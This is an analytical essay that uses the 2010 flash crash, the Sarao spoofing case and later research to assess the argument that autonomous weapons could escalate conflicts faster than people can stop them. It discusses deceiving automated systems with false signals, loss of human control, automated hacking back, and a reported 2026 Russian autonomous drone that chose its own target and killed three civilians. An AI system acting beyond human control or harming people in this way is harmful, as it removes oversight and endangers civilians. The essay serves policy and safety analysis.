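# The 2010 flash crash as an analogy for escalation between autonomous weapons

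## What happened in the US markets on 6 May 2010

The flash crash was a rapid, deep fall in US share prices on the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but most prices returned to ordinary levels within about half an hour. During the fall, automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses the episode as an analogy for war. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Scharre argues that if opposing forces both fielded such weapons, their automated interactions could start or widen a conflict before anyone could halt it, which he calls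 a flash war. Markets have circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause or limit activity when it crosses a set threshold. "There's no good way to do that in warfare," Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He had drawn the same contrast in Foreign Policy (2018).

The official account comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Twelve days after the crash, they issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their full findings, the joint report, to 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited text of the joint report's summary. The two commissions expressed no view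 on the staff findings. All times are US Eastern.

### Futures, resting orders and liquidity

The crash began in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a fixed later date at a price agreed today. The E-mini tracks the S&P 500, the main index of 500 large US companies, and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge. If the index drops, the gain on the contracts roughly offsets the loss on the shares. At that afternoon's prices, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares.

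Traders on an exchange post offers to buy or sell at a stated price. An offer that no one accepts immediately stays on the exchange's list as a resting order. A seller in a hurry sells to the buyers who have left resting orders. Suppose buyers have left orders for 500 contracts at 1,120 and another 500 at 1,119. Someone who sells 300 contracts gets 1,120 for all of them, but someone who sells 5,000 fills both sets of orders and has to sell the other 4,000 at whatever lower prices buyers have bid.

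Much of what went wrong on 6 May stemmed from the difference between liquidity and volume. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb an order without a large change in price, and it depends on the orders waiting to be filled. Volume is the number of contracts that have changed hands, and it can rise sharply while liquidity falls.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold only small positions. They act as middlemen, buying from someone who wants to sell now and hoping to resell a moment later at a slightly higher price. The staffs found that these firms typically traded a very large number of E-mini contracts but did not let their combined holding grow beyond three or four thousand in either direction. So a seller with 75,000 contracts could sell to them for a while but could not expect them to keep more than a small fraction. The rest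 had to go to other buyers, chiefly those the staffs called fundamental buyers, who buy in order to hold.

### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

Trading opened that morning to bad news about European government debt. At an 8:30 a.m. press conference, the European Central Bank did not discuss buying Greek bonds. The yearly cost of insuring Greek debt against default rose from about 8.4% of the sum insured to about 9.4%. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days, was 22.5% above its opening level, and the Dow was down about 2.5%. The CFTC and SEC staffs described the hours up to about 2:40 as "a significant, but not extraordinary, down day".

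The total value of resting orders to buy E-minis fell 55%, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The staffs did not name the firm. According to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, which had said in May that it did not intentionally disrupt the markets.

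The order was very large, but the staffs counted two single-day selling programs of that size or larger in the E-mini over the previous twelve months, one of them by the same firm. For that earlier sale, the firm's traders entered some orders by hand over the course of a day and left others to several automated programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the firm used a single program whose only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes.

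A volume rule limits a seller to a small share of trading. This is sensible because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so the seller should not overwhelm them. The rule fails when volume rises for some other reason.

The staffs concluded that high-frequency traders probably bought the first batches, along with other middlemen and some fundamental buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small gaps between the prices of closely related assets, also bought E-minis. As they did, they sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

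The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, so they were now selling alongside the program they had been buying from. The E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3% in those four minutes. In the same period, the high-frequency traders bought and sold a total of nearly 140,000 contracts, about 70 times the number by which they reduced their holding.

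### How recycled trading sped up the selling

That churning raised trading volume, which set the pace of the selling program. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders then start passing contracts among themselves. Each pass counts as a trade, so the minute's volume doubles to 20,000 even though nobody wants to hold more contracts than before. The program raises its sales to 1,800. The same traders buy the additional 900 contracts and resell them, which increases the volume again.

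In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Pete Kyle likewise says that the surge in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

How far such a loop runs depends on how many times each contract changes hands. Let other traders account for a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and let each contract that the program sells change hands *r* times within the minute, counting its first sale. The program's sales in the next minute are then

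0.09 × (10,000 + *r* × this minute's sales).

If nobody resells anything, *r* is 1 and the program's sales level off at about 990 contracts a minute. If *r* is 5, they level off at about 1,640. If *r* is above 1/0.09, or roughly 11, sales grow every minute until the order is complete or the buyers are gone. The real market was more complicated, partly because the high-frequency traders were also reselling other people's contracts, but the calculation shows why a rule that looks cautious at 9% gives little protection once middlemen trade mainly with each other.

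By 2:45 high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same positions back and forth, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all E-mini trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in that time, to 1,056, its low for the day. Resting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, while the selling program still had about 40,000 to sell.

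The program was one of many sellers. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while all fundamental sellers together sold more than 80,000 net. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days, but still about 30,000 too few to match the selling. The staffs cautiously suggested that prices were moving too fast for more buyers to be able or willing to step in.

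At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buying interest rose. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53.

The selling program kept going through the recovery and finished at about 2:51. By the staffs' figures, it sold more than half of its contracts in roughly the last six minutes, while prices were rising, at over twice its average pace during the fall. Its sales alone cannot explain the direction of prices, which turned because more people were willing to buy.

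### The second crisis, in individual shares

The stock market's worst prices of the day came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the Dow, fell to its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, about 36% below its price at 2:40.

Share trading relies on market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. Many of them set their automated systems to pause trading if prices moved beyond a preset limit, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. At about 2:45, after the plunge in the E-mini and SPY, many of these systems paused at around the same time.

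People now had to decide whether to switch their systems back on. In interviews with the regulators' staffs, they said they had worried that the prices on their screens might come from faulty data, and that the exchanges might later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm having bought shares without having sold them, or the reverse. They also considered their firms' risk limits and the day's profits and losses, and were unsure whether their computers could handle the flood of orders. Because so many kinds of securities had dropped together, some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. The fear was reasonable, since from inside one firm a fall caused by trading programs would have looked much the same as one caused by a real disaster for the first few minutes.

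Some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and others offered to trade smaller amounts. A significant number withdrew completely. Firms that switched to trading by hand could keep up with only some of the stocks they traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Other firms, which normally filled small investors' orders themselves without going to an exchange, now sent most of them to the public exchanges, where the orders competed for the few remaining bids.

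Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. An ordinary stop-loss order then sells at the best price available, however low. For some shares, that price was a stub quote, a token bid of as little as one cent. Market makers posted stub quotes to meet a formal duty to offer prices at all times, and did not expect anyone to trade on them. Stub quotes to sell ran as high as $100,000.

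Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs executed over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these trades. A preliminary count by CFTC and SEC staff found about 11,500 trades at losses of 90% or more, but only about 7,200 at losses between 40% and 90%. Once a share's real buyers had gone, little slowed its fall to the stub quotes. Exchange-traded funds, the category that includes SPY, made up about 70% of the securities that lost 60% or more.

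These cases were exceptions. Over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. As firms checked their data and resumed trading, the prices of most securities returned to normal by about 3:00. The Dow closed at 10,520.32, down 3.2% on the day.

Pausing was prudent for any single firm. The staffs observed that one participant's withdrawal may not matter much to the market, but a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. The five-second halt at the CME had stopped both buyers and sellers of the E-mini, whereas the private pauses removed a large share of the buyers without stopping the people who wanted to sell.

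### What the staffs blamed

In May the staffs had reported no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. The joint report, as summarized in MarketWatch, attributes the crash to a combination of human decisions and interactions between trading programs. People at the mutual fund company chose a crude program for a huge order and started it in a market already under stress, timing that one CFTC staff member called "unfortunate". The program then interacted with other firms' trading programs, and together they quickly used up the market's liquidity.

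The firm's earlier sale, which spread just as many contracts over more than five hours, is the best evidence that the choice of program mattered. But the staffs described the market on 6 May as "already under stress", so market conditions may have differed as well as the method, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Later researchers have disputed how much of the crash the selling program explains, and US prosecutors went on to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause it.

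According to the staffs' account, people made the important decisions before 2:32, when someone chose the program, and after 2:45, when employees at many firms chose to stay out of the market. The steepest part of the fall came between those times, in the four and a half minutes from 2:41.

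## Who or what caused the crash: later research and the Sarao prosecution

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found no change in how the fastest traders behaved as prices fell on 6 May. This suggests that their trading programs did not malfunction, so better testing might not be enough to prevent another flash crash.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" used a record of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. It picked out the middlemen from more than 15,000 accounts, meaning those that bought and sold all day but held little at any moment. It classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders, about 15 of which were active on an average day, and the other 190 or so as market makers. It sorted the accounts using only their trades from 3 to 5 May, so a firm that behaved quite differently on 6 May, the day of the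 crash, stayed in its group and the change in its behaviour would be visible.

The high-frequency traders' combined holdings stayed within their usual limit of about 4,000 contracts on all four days, and the market makers' stayed below 1,500. The researchers measured how each group's buying and selling in every second related to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. They then tested whether this relationship was different between 2:32 and 2:45:28 on 6 May. It clearly was for market makers, but for high-frequency traders only one of the price coefficients shifted significantly, and a joint test found no significant change.

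Even on the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to sell just before the price dropped. They made 55% of the aggressive sales in the last 100 contracts before a fall in the best bid, compared with 34% overall. They took the last buy orders at the old price, and once the price had fallen, their share of aggressive sales dropped to 15%. Market makers more often bought as prices fell, and on 6 May they kept what they had bought until after the five-second pause.

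Programs that were behaving as usual therefore contributed to the crash. Selling ahead of a fall does little harm when there are many other buyers, but it is dangerous when someone is selling 75,000 contracts into a thin market. Testing each program under ordinary conditions might have found nothing wrong.

This evidence is limited because Kirilenko and his co-authors could see trades but not the orders that firms withdrew, and a test that detects no change does not prove there was none. The high-frequency traders' share of volume did fall, from 34% to 29%. The study also does not independently confirm the joint report, which drew on an early version of it. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

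### Sarao's layered orders

That account doesn't involve deception. But in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, London police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Spoofing works because traders can see orders before anyone fills them. The CME displayed the total number of contracts at each of the ten best buy and sell prices, without the names of the traders. Many people and programs treated a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price was about to drop, so an order could move the price without being filled.

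The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how Sarao exploited this. One of his programs placed a block of sell orders, typically five, slightly above the lowest price at which anyone was offering to sell. If that price was 1,120, the program might offer 600 contracts at 1,120.75, another 600 at 1,121, and so on in steps of a quarter of a point, the smallest the exchange allowed. Buyers would take all the cheaper offers first. If the lowest offer fell to 1,119, the program moved the whole block down by a point, usually in less than half a second. Other traders saw 3,000 contracts apparently for sale, but the program kept the orders above the lowest offer, where they were unlikely to trade. Of the 19,888 orders the program placed over the years, only 90 traded even in part.

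Sarao made money by selling contracts, pushing the price down with the false orders and buying the contracts back at a lower price. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016) quotes e-mails in which he was frank about this with his programmer. In one he asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because otherwise people would notice, "rendering my spoofing pointless". He wanted only a small effect, and while the program was on, the price fell by an average of slightly more than one quarter-point step.

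On 6 May he ran it for over four hours and 25 minutes in total. The longest stretch began at 12:17 p.m. Eastern time and was unusually long even for him. His five orders came to 3,000 contracts, and at about 2:13 he added a sixth, bringing the total to 3,600 contracts worth around $200 million. Over that stretch the orders made up 20% to 29% of all displayed sell orders, and by 2:40 they nearly equalled all the buy orders.

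Sarao switched the program off at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He also spoofed by hand from 1:33 to 2:45, placing 135 sell orders for a total of 32,046 contracts and cancelling 132 of the orders without a trade.

### What Sarao admitted

Prosecutors charged Sarao with 22 counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to two, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The wire fraud count covered his scheme from 2009 to 2014, including 6 May 2010. The spoofing count concerned five orders he placed on 10 March 2014. Neither count required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash, and the facts he admitted in the plea agreement do not include causing it.

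He went further in the CFTC's civil case, where he admitted creating artificial prices on 6 May and contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He also admitted every allegation in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), including that this imbalance contributed to market conditions that caused the E-mini to fall by 3.61%. This is some evidence for the authorities' view, though not strong, because Sarao was settling the case, no court tested the claim about the fall at trial, and the settlement barred him from publicly denying it afterwards. He knew what he had intended, but he knew no better than anyone else how thousands of other traders would have behaved without him.

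The court ordered Sarao to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in gains. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement, his lawyers at Dechert (2020) reported. He had spent four months in a London jail after his arrest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, prosecutors had asked for leniency, citing his help with other cases and his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome.

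### Testing the claim against the order book

The authorities argue that Sarao's orders helped reduce liquidity, which left the market vulnerable. Their strongest evidence is the size of his orders and how long he kept them in place. However, the CFTC alleged that prices typically rebounded when he turned the program off, and this time they plunged. This is evidence against the layered orders directly pushing prices down at the moment of the crash, but two hours of false selling pressure could still have driven buyers away beforehand.

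In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the claim with the CME's record of orders as well as trades, timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the half hour before the crash. The surplus was at the fifth to tenth best prices, while orders at the four best prices looked fairly balanced. This pattern fits what Sarao was doing.

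Did a surplus that far from the current price predict a fall? The researchers took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, including 6 May, and fitted the equation

price change over five seconds = *a* + *b* × (sell orders − buy orders in the previous five seconds) + error.

They scaled *b* to show the effect of 2,400 extra sell contracts, the typical size of Sarao's layering. At the fourth to seventh best prices, where he usually placed them, the extra orders were associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with the E-mini's fall of about 500 basis points in the crash. Without 6 May in the sample, this effect was not statistically significant. They found no significant effect for the second and third best prices combined, which were nearer to his manual orders.

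The five-second effect may understate Sarao's impact, because his orders stayed up for more than two hours. Even if the effect, scaled up to 3,600 contracts, recurred in full every five seconds from 12:17 to 2:40, the total would be about 35 basis points, or 0.35%. That would matter to someone trading thousands of contracts, but it is a small part of the day's fall.

The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, concluded that such imbalances do affect prices. Aldrich and his co-authors estimated an effect for the whole order book that was similar to Hendershott's in direction and size, but not statistically significant. So the two sides disagree less about the size of the usual effect than about what it implies for the afternoon of the crash.

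Aldrich and colleagues concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result. They found it sufficient to explain the crash as the joint report had, by a stressed market and a badly executed large order. They also pointed out that he spoofed on many other days without a similar crash. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because spoofing that does nothing in a healthy market might matter in one already short of buyers. The regression has a related weakness, because an average over mostly ordinary days may not describe a panic. The researchers accepted that nobody could now disprove that some programs were watching for distant sell orders and withdrew because of them.

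They built a simulation to show that a crash could happen without a spoofer. It had two high-frequency traders and a third trader who acted at random and represented everyone else. They defined a crash as a 5% price move within about a minute. None of 100 runs ended in a crash when the third trader made 80% of the moves, but 53 did when it made 50%, and 68 did when its orders were also tilted towards selling. They had programmed the high-frequency traders to chase falling prices, so the result shows only that a crash of this kind is possible without deception.

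### Broken links and late prices

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the arbitrage linking the E-mini to the stock market broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in the E-mini market alone. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

Menkveld and Yueshen put the break at roughly 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for about three minutes. The break therefore cannot have started the fall, though it could have worsened the last minute of it and disrupted the recovery. They call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

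Aldrich and his co-authors found another possible cause in the public price feed. From 2:42:45, some reports of SPY trades made away from the exchanges arrived late, and for three and a half minutes they were not marked as late. As a result, the feed jumped back and forth between current and outdated prices. This may have led programs to stop trading, or the heavy trading may have caused the delays; the researchers could not tell which. They also found that the market did not turn upwards until about 15 seconds after the CME's pause had ended, so the pause may not fully explain the recovery.

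More recent work still supports the large order as the trigger. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared five market disruptions from 1929 to 2010 and found that the sales involved were large enough to explain them, after adjusting for how quickly each market normally trades. Kyle also co-wrote the study of high-frequency traders, so this evidence is not entirely independent. Still, the order is the best-supported of the proposed triggers, and Sarao's part in the crash remains unproven.

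### Deception and attribution

Whether or not Sarao caused the crash, his success in fooling other traders' programs matters for the analogy with war. He worked out which signals the programs relied on and supplied false ones through the same channel as everyone else, without hacking anything. The district court found that he induced others to trade in thousands of instances. An enemy could try to deceive autonomous weapons in a similar way, with decoys or fake radio signals. The deceiver may not control what follows. Sarao wanted small price movements but, if the authorities are right, he contributed to a fall hundreds of times larger.

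The regulators' staffs published a full explanation of the crash in under five months, and it did not rely on Sarao. The authorities took years to identify and pursue him, as Fortune (2016) noted, although the CME had a record of the orders and regulators could match trades to accounts. Inexperience explains part of the delay. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, Sarao himself taught investigators how to spot cheating in the order book, and the government then reprogrammed its detection software. Expertise alone does not settle what role he played, however, since researchers with the order data still disputed it.

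Opposing armies would have no shared record like the CME's. Each would have its own sensor data and software, and strong reasons to keep both secret. A government under attack might easily see where a missile came from, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a commander had ordered the launch, a program had misread the situation, or a third party had tricked the program. It would also have far less time to find out than the roughly five years that passed before Sarao was charged.

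## From flash crash to flash war: Scharre's argument tested

Scharre argues that military rivalry rewards speed, and that militaries take people out of decisions to gain it. Nobody can test opposing forces' systems together before they fight, so when the systems meet, their interaction may surprise both sides and escalate before anyone can stop it. This argument does not depend on who caused the flash crash. Scharre set it out in his book *Army of None* (2018) and in a Foreign Policy article, the opening of which appears in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works. He returned to it in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

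### Comparing the argument with the crash

Scharre illustrates the pressure for speed with a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if a rival's machines make bad decisions but faster. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Work as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force the United States to reconsider.

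Trading firms have already competed on speed, with the fastest able to sell just before the price dropped. But a trading firm can check every evening whether a faster program made money, while a military may not find out whether a faster weapon helps until it fights a war. Scharre says this makes militaries cautious about new ways of fighting. He also cites a Bloomberg estimate that artificial intelligence (AI) took up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, which he thinks is far too little to call an arms race. So competition probably pushes militaries toward speed more slowly than it pushed traders.

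Militaries already let machines make some decisions. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences with an automatic mode, which a person switches on when missiles may arrive too fast for the crew to respond. Scharre expects this narrow use of automation to grow until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front, with commanders watching like coaches on the sidelines. Cost also favours autonomy, because each remotely controlled drone needs its own pilot, whereas one person could launch a hundred autonomous drones.

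The crash fits this part of the argument well, since people had little role in its steepest minutes. Yet the selling program ran for about 20 minutes, in principle long enough for someone at the firm to switch it off. People can lose control of a process even when they have time to stop it, if they do not realise what it is doing.

Trading programs are easier to test than autonomous weapons. Testing each program alone might not have revealed the danger, but the programs had at least traded with each other every working day. Opposing weapons might meet for the first time in a crisis, and Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test or train for such an encounter. Scharre allows that in a long war like the one in Ukraine, an army could collect good data on its enemy. The danger of surprise is therefore greatest before a war or in its first days, when leaders still have the best chance of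 containing the conflict.

Scharre gives the example of a surprise in which an autonomous boat or drone causes a collision in the South China Sea. The other side would not know whether anyone had intended it. Traders faced a similar uncertainty about the falling prices on 6 May. Scharre points out that human commanders can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts that software would understand the consequences of its actions as they do.

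### Growing replies and a fast loop

Whether a surprise turns into a flash war depends on how strongly and how quickly each side replies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one side fires a single shot and that each shot draws an average of 1.5 shots in return. After ten rounds of reply, the total is

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 171 shots.

If each shot draws only 0.8 shots in return, the exchange dies out after a total of about five shots, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The threshold is one return shot for each shot fired. Similarly, the crash's selling program could keep increasing its sales only if each contract it sold led it to sell more than one in the next minute.

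A flash war needs short rounds as well as growing replies. If each round takes two seconds, ten rounds take 20 seconds, and the exchange is over before anyone understands it. If each round is a 20-minute missile flight, ten rounds take three hours and 20 minutes. After the first hour, the two sides have fired only about eight shots, and their leaders still have time to find out what happened.

Speed or a feedback loop alone may do little harm. Altmann and Sauer describe how two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The price took weeks to climb that far, and one of the sellers intervened before anyone bought the book. A ship's automatic defences fire within seconds, but if they only shoot down incoming missiles, they give the other side little to retaliate against.

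The illustration leaves out the supply of weapons. High-frequency traders could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely, but an army can fire each missile only once. An exchange of missiles must end when the missiles run out, though the damage by then could be enormous.

### Physical limits and the cyber exception

Scharre himself says that AI will not remove the physical limits on how fast war can move, because missiles and aircraft still need time to cover long distances. He estimates that a missile exchange might take several hours, perhaps ten, and that even a lightning ground invasion would take at least days. These times rule out the two-second loop for most of a major war.

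The loop could be that fast where the weapons are already close together. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms facing each other during a political crisis, with software that has to evade or counterattack within a split second. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could set them off. This is the nearest physical equivalent to the E-mini market on 6 May. But the fight would begin locally, and to become a larger war it would have to draw in distant forces or political leaders, who are slower to act. The automatic phase might last seconds, while the rest of the escalation might take hours or days.

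Slower escalation helps only if people use the time. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had minutes to judge whether a warning of five incoming US missiles was real. He distrusted the new satellite system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov had about as much time as the mutual fund company had while its program was selling, but he knew something might be wrong and was looking for it.

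Cyber conflict has fewer physical limits. Scharre says that Russian cyberattacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds, and that a whole cyber conflict could unfold in minutes. He thinks its tempo is closer to that of financial trading and expects people to cede control there much sooner than elsewhere. In *Army of None* he discusses automated "hacking back", in which a program counterattacks the computers an attack came from. Attackers often work through other people's hijacked machines, so a counterattack could easily hit a third party. He warned that automated hacking back could cause a "flash cyberwar", but knew of no public example of it.

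A cyber exchange could also lead to physical war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how an autonomous cyber program might accidentally enter an opponent's strategic military networks during a crisis. The opponent could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The fast loop would then give slower human decision-makers a reason to start a war.

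In December 2025 Scharre expected small swarms in perhaps 15 to 20 years, and something approaching machine-speed war in 30 or 40. He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly militaries adopt new technology and learn to use it. These dates are very uncertain, since he also said that AI keeps surprising him and that things he once expected by about 2040 were already happening.

### What would stop the escalation?

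Falling prices eventually attract buyers, because someone who thought a share was worth $60 has a reason to buy it at $40 without being ordered to. On 6 May buyers soon returned, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. An attack gives the victim no similar incentive to restore calm, and the deaths it causes cannot be reversed. The victim may well retaliate, particularly if the public demands it. Scharre recalls the slogan "Remember the Maine", which Americans took up after a US warship sank in 1898.

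This is probably the greatest weakness of the analogy, and it makes war look more dangerous than the market. Still, retaliation is not automatic when people are in charge. Scharre does not think a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse. Fear of destruction can also restrain both sides. Horowitz and his co-authors note that the prospect of mutual destruction gave the United States and the Soviet Union strong reasons to prevent accidental war. In the illustration, people can bring the number of return shots below one only if the loop is slow enough for them to take part.

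In one respect, war could be safer than the stock market. When trading firms paused their programs on 6 May, they removed buyers and made the fall in share prices worse. A weapon that holds fire when its operators are confused avoids adding to the escalation. But holding fire could be disastrous if the attack is real.

Fear of a quick defeat can drive escalation even without machines reacting rapidly to one another. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, reports political scientist Michael Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that expects to lose within hours has reason to act early. According to Horowitz and his co-authors, it might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to launch, or plan to strike first. People would make all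 of these decisions because they expected the machines to be fast, possibly before any autonomous weapon had fired. This differs from Scharre's flash war, in which the machines themselves act too fast for people.

Automation might also give leaders more time. The same paper suggests that software could sort the large amounts of data from satellites and other sensors and show leaders that no surprise attack was under way. It could also make military communications harder to disrupt. But the paper adds that some kinds of automation may be useful when one side has them and harmful when both do. If only one side can react in seconds, its leaders may gain time to think, but if both can, each has to worry about the other's speed.

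### How others use the analogy

Many writers describe the crash without mentioning the human decision that probably triggered it, an order to sell 75,000 contracts. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says that trading algorithms without sufficient oversight "caused" a trillion-dollar crash in about 36 minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, attributes the crash to a feedback loop that amplified "ordinary market fluctuations", though the sell order was hardly an ordinary fluctuation. It warns that automated retaliation could likewise turn an error into a flash war. Altmann and Sauer also leave out the order, saying only that high-frequency trading played an "essential role".

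Omitting the sell order changes what the crash suggests about autonomous weapons. If trading programs had produced the crash from ordinary fluctuations, it would suggest that such weapons could start a war out of almost nothing. With the order included, the crash is better evidence that automated systems can magnify a large human action taken at a bad moment. The closest military equivalent might be a big exercise or a limited strike during a crisis, which the other side's weapons then treat as the start of a larger attack. Scharre's argument survives, but the crash better supports the claim that autonomous weapons could widen a conflict than the claim that they could start one.

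Other versions make more limited claims. CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) introduces an article by the philosopher David Danks with the "runaway interactions" behind flash crashes. It asks whether military systems could become unstable in the same way, leaving open how likely this is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares feedback loops between weapons with those between trading algorithms, and stresses that a market crash costs only money. Altmann and Sauer also point out that international politics lacks an authority like a stock exchange's, which can enforce shared rules on everyone.

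*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar danger in a scenario where militaries give millions of border drones fixed "red lines". One violation triggers an automated response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and this repeats until there is a global war. In this scenario, people wrote the escalation into the rules. The scenario shows how such a war could happen, but not that any government would adopt such rigid rules.

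### Incidents and simulations

Scharre identifies no clear historical case of accidental war, either in his own work or in his paper with Horowitz. The paper does say that unintended escalation has happened, both in crises and in wars already under way. This record is only partly reassuring, because in the past people made the decisions and often had time to check.

Scharre mentions deadly friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an automated US air and missile defence system. The incidents show that such a system can fail in combat even though militaries have decades of experience with the technology. But the victims were on the same side as the Patriot's operators, and no enemy system fired back in response.

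More recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the New York Times, says the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but found small Nvidia computers and code showing which kinds of targets the drones could recognise. The investigators believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that it then selected its own final target, such as a propane tank.

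An experimental Russian AI-controlled drone missed its target when it failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-annexed Crimea.

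The strike came only seven months after Scharre had predicted isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. It is good evidence that armies will give up control over the last part of an attack. Without a radio link, nobody could have called the drone back. But the strike provides little evidence about escalation, because the petrol station had no weapons to fire back with.

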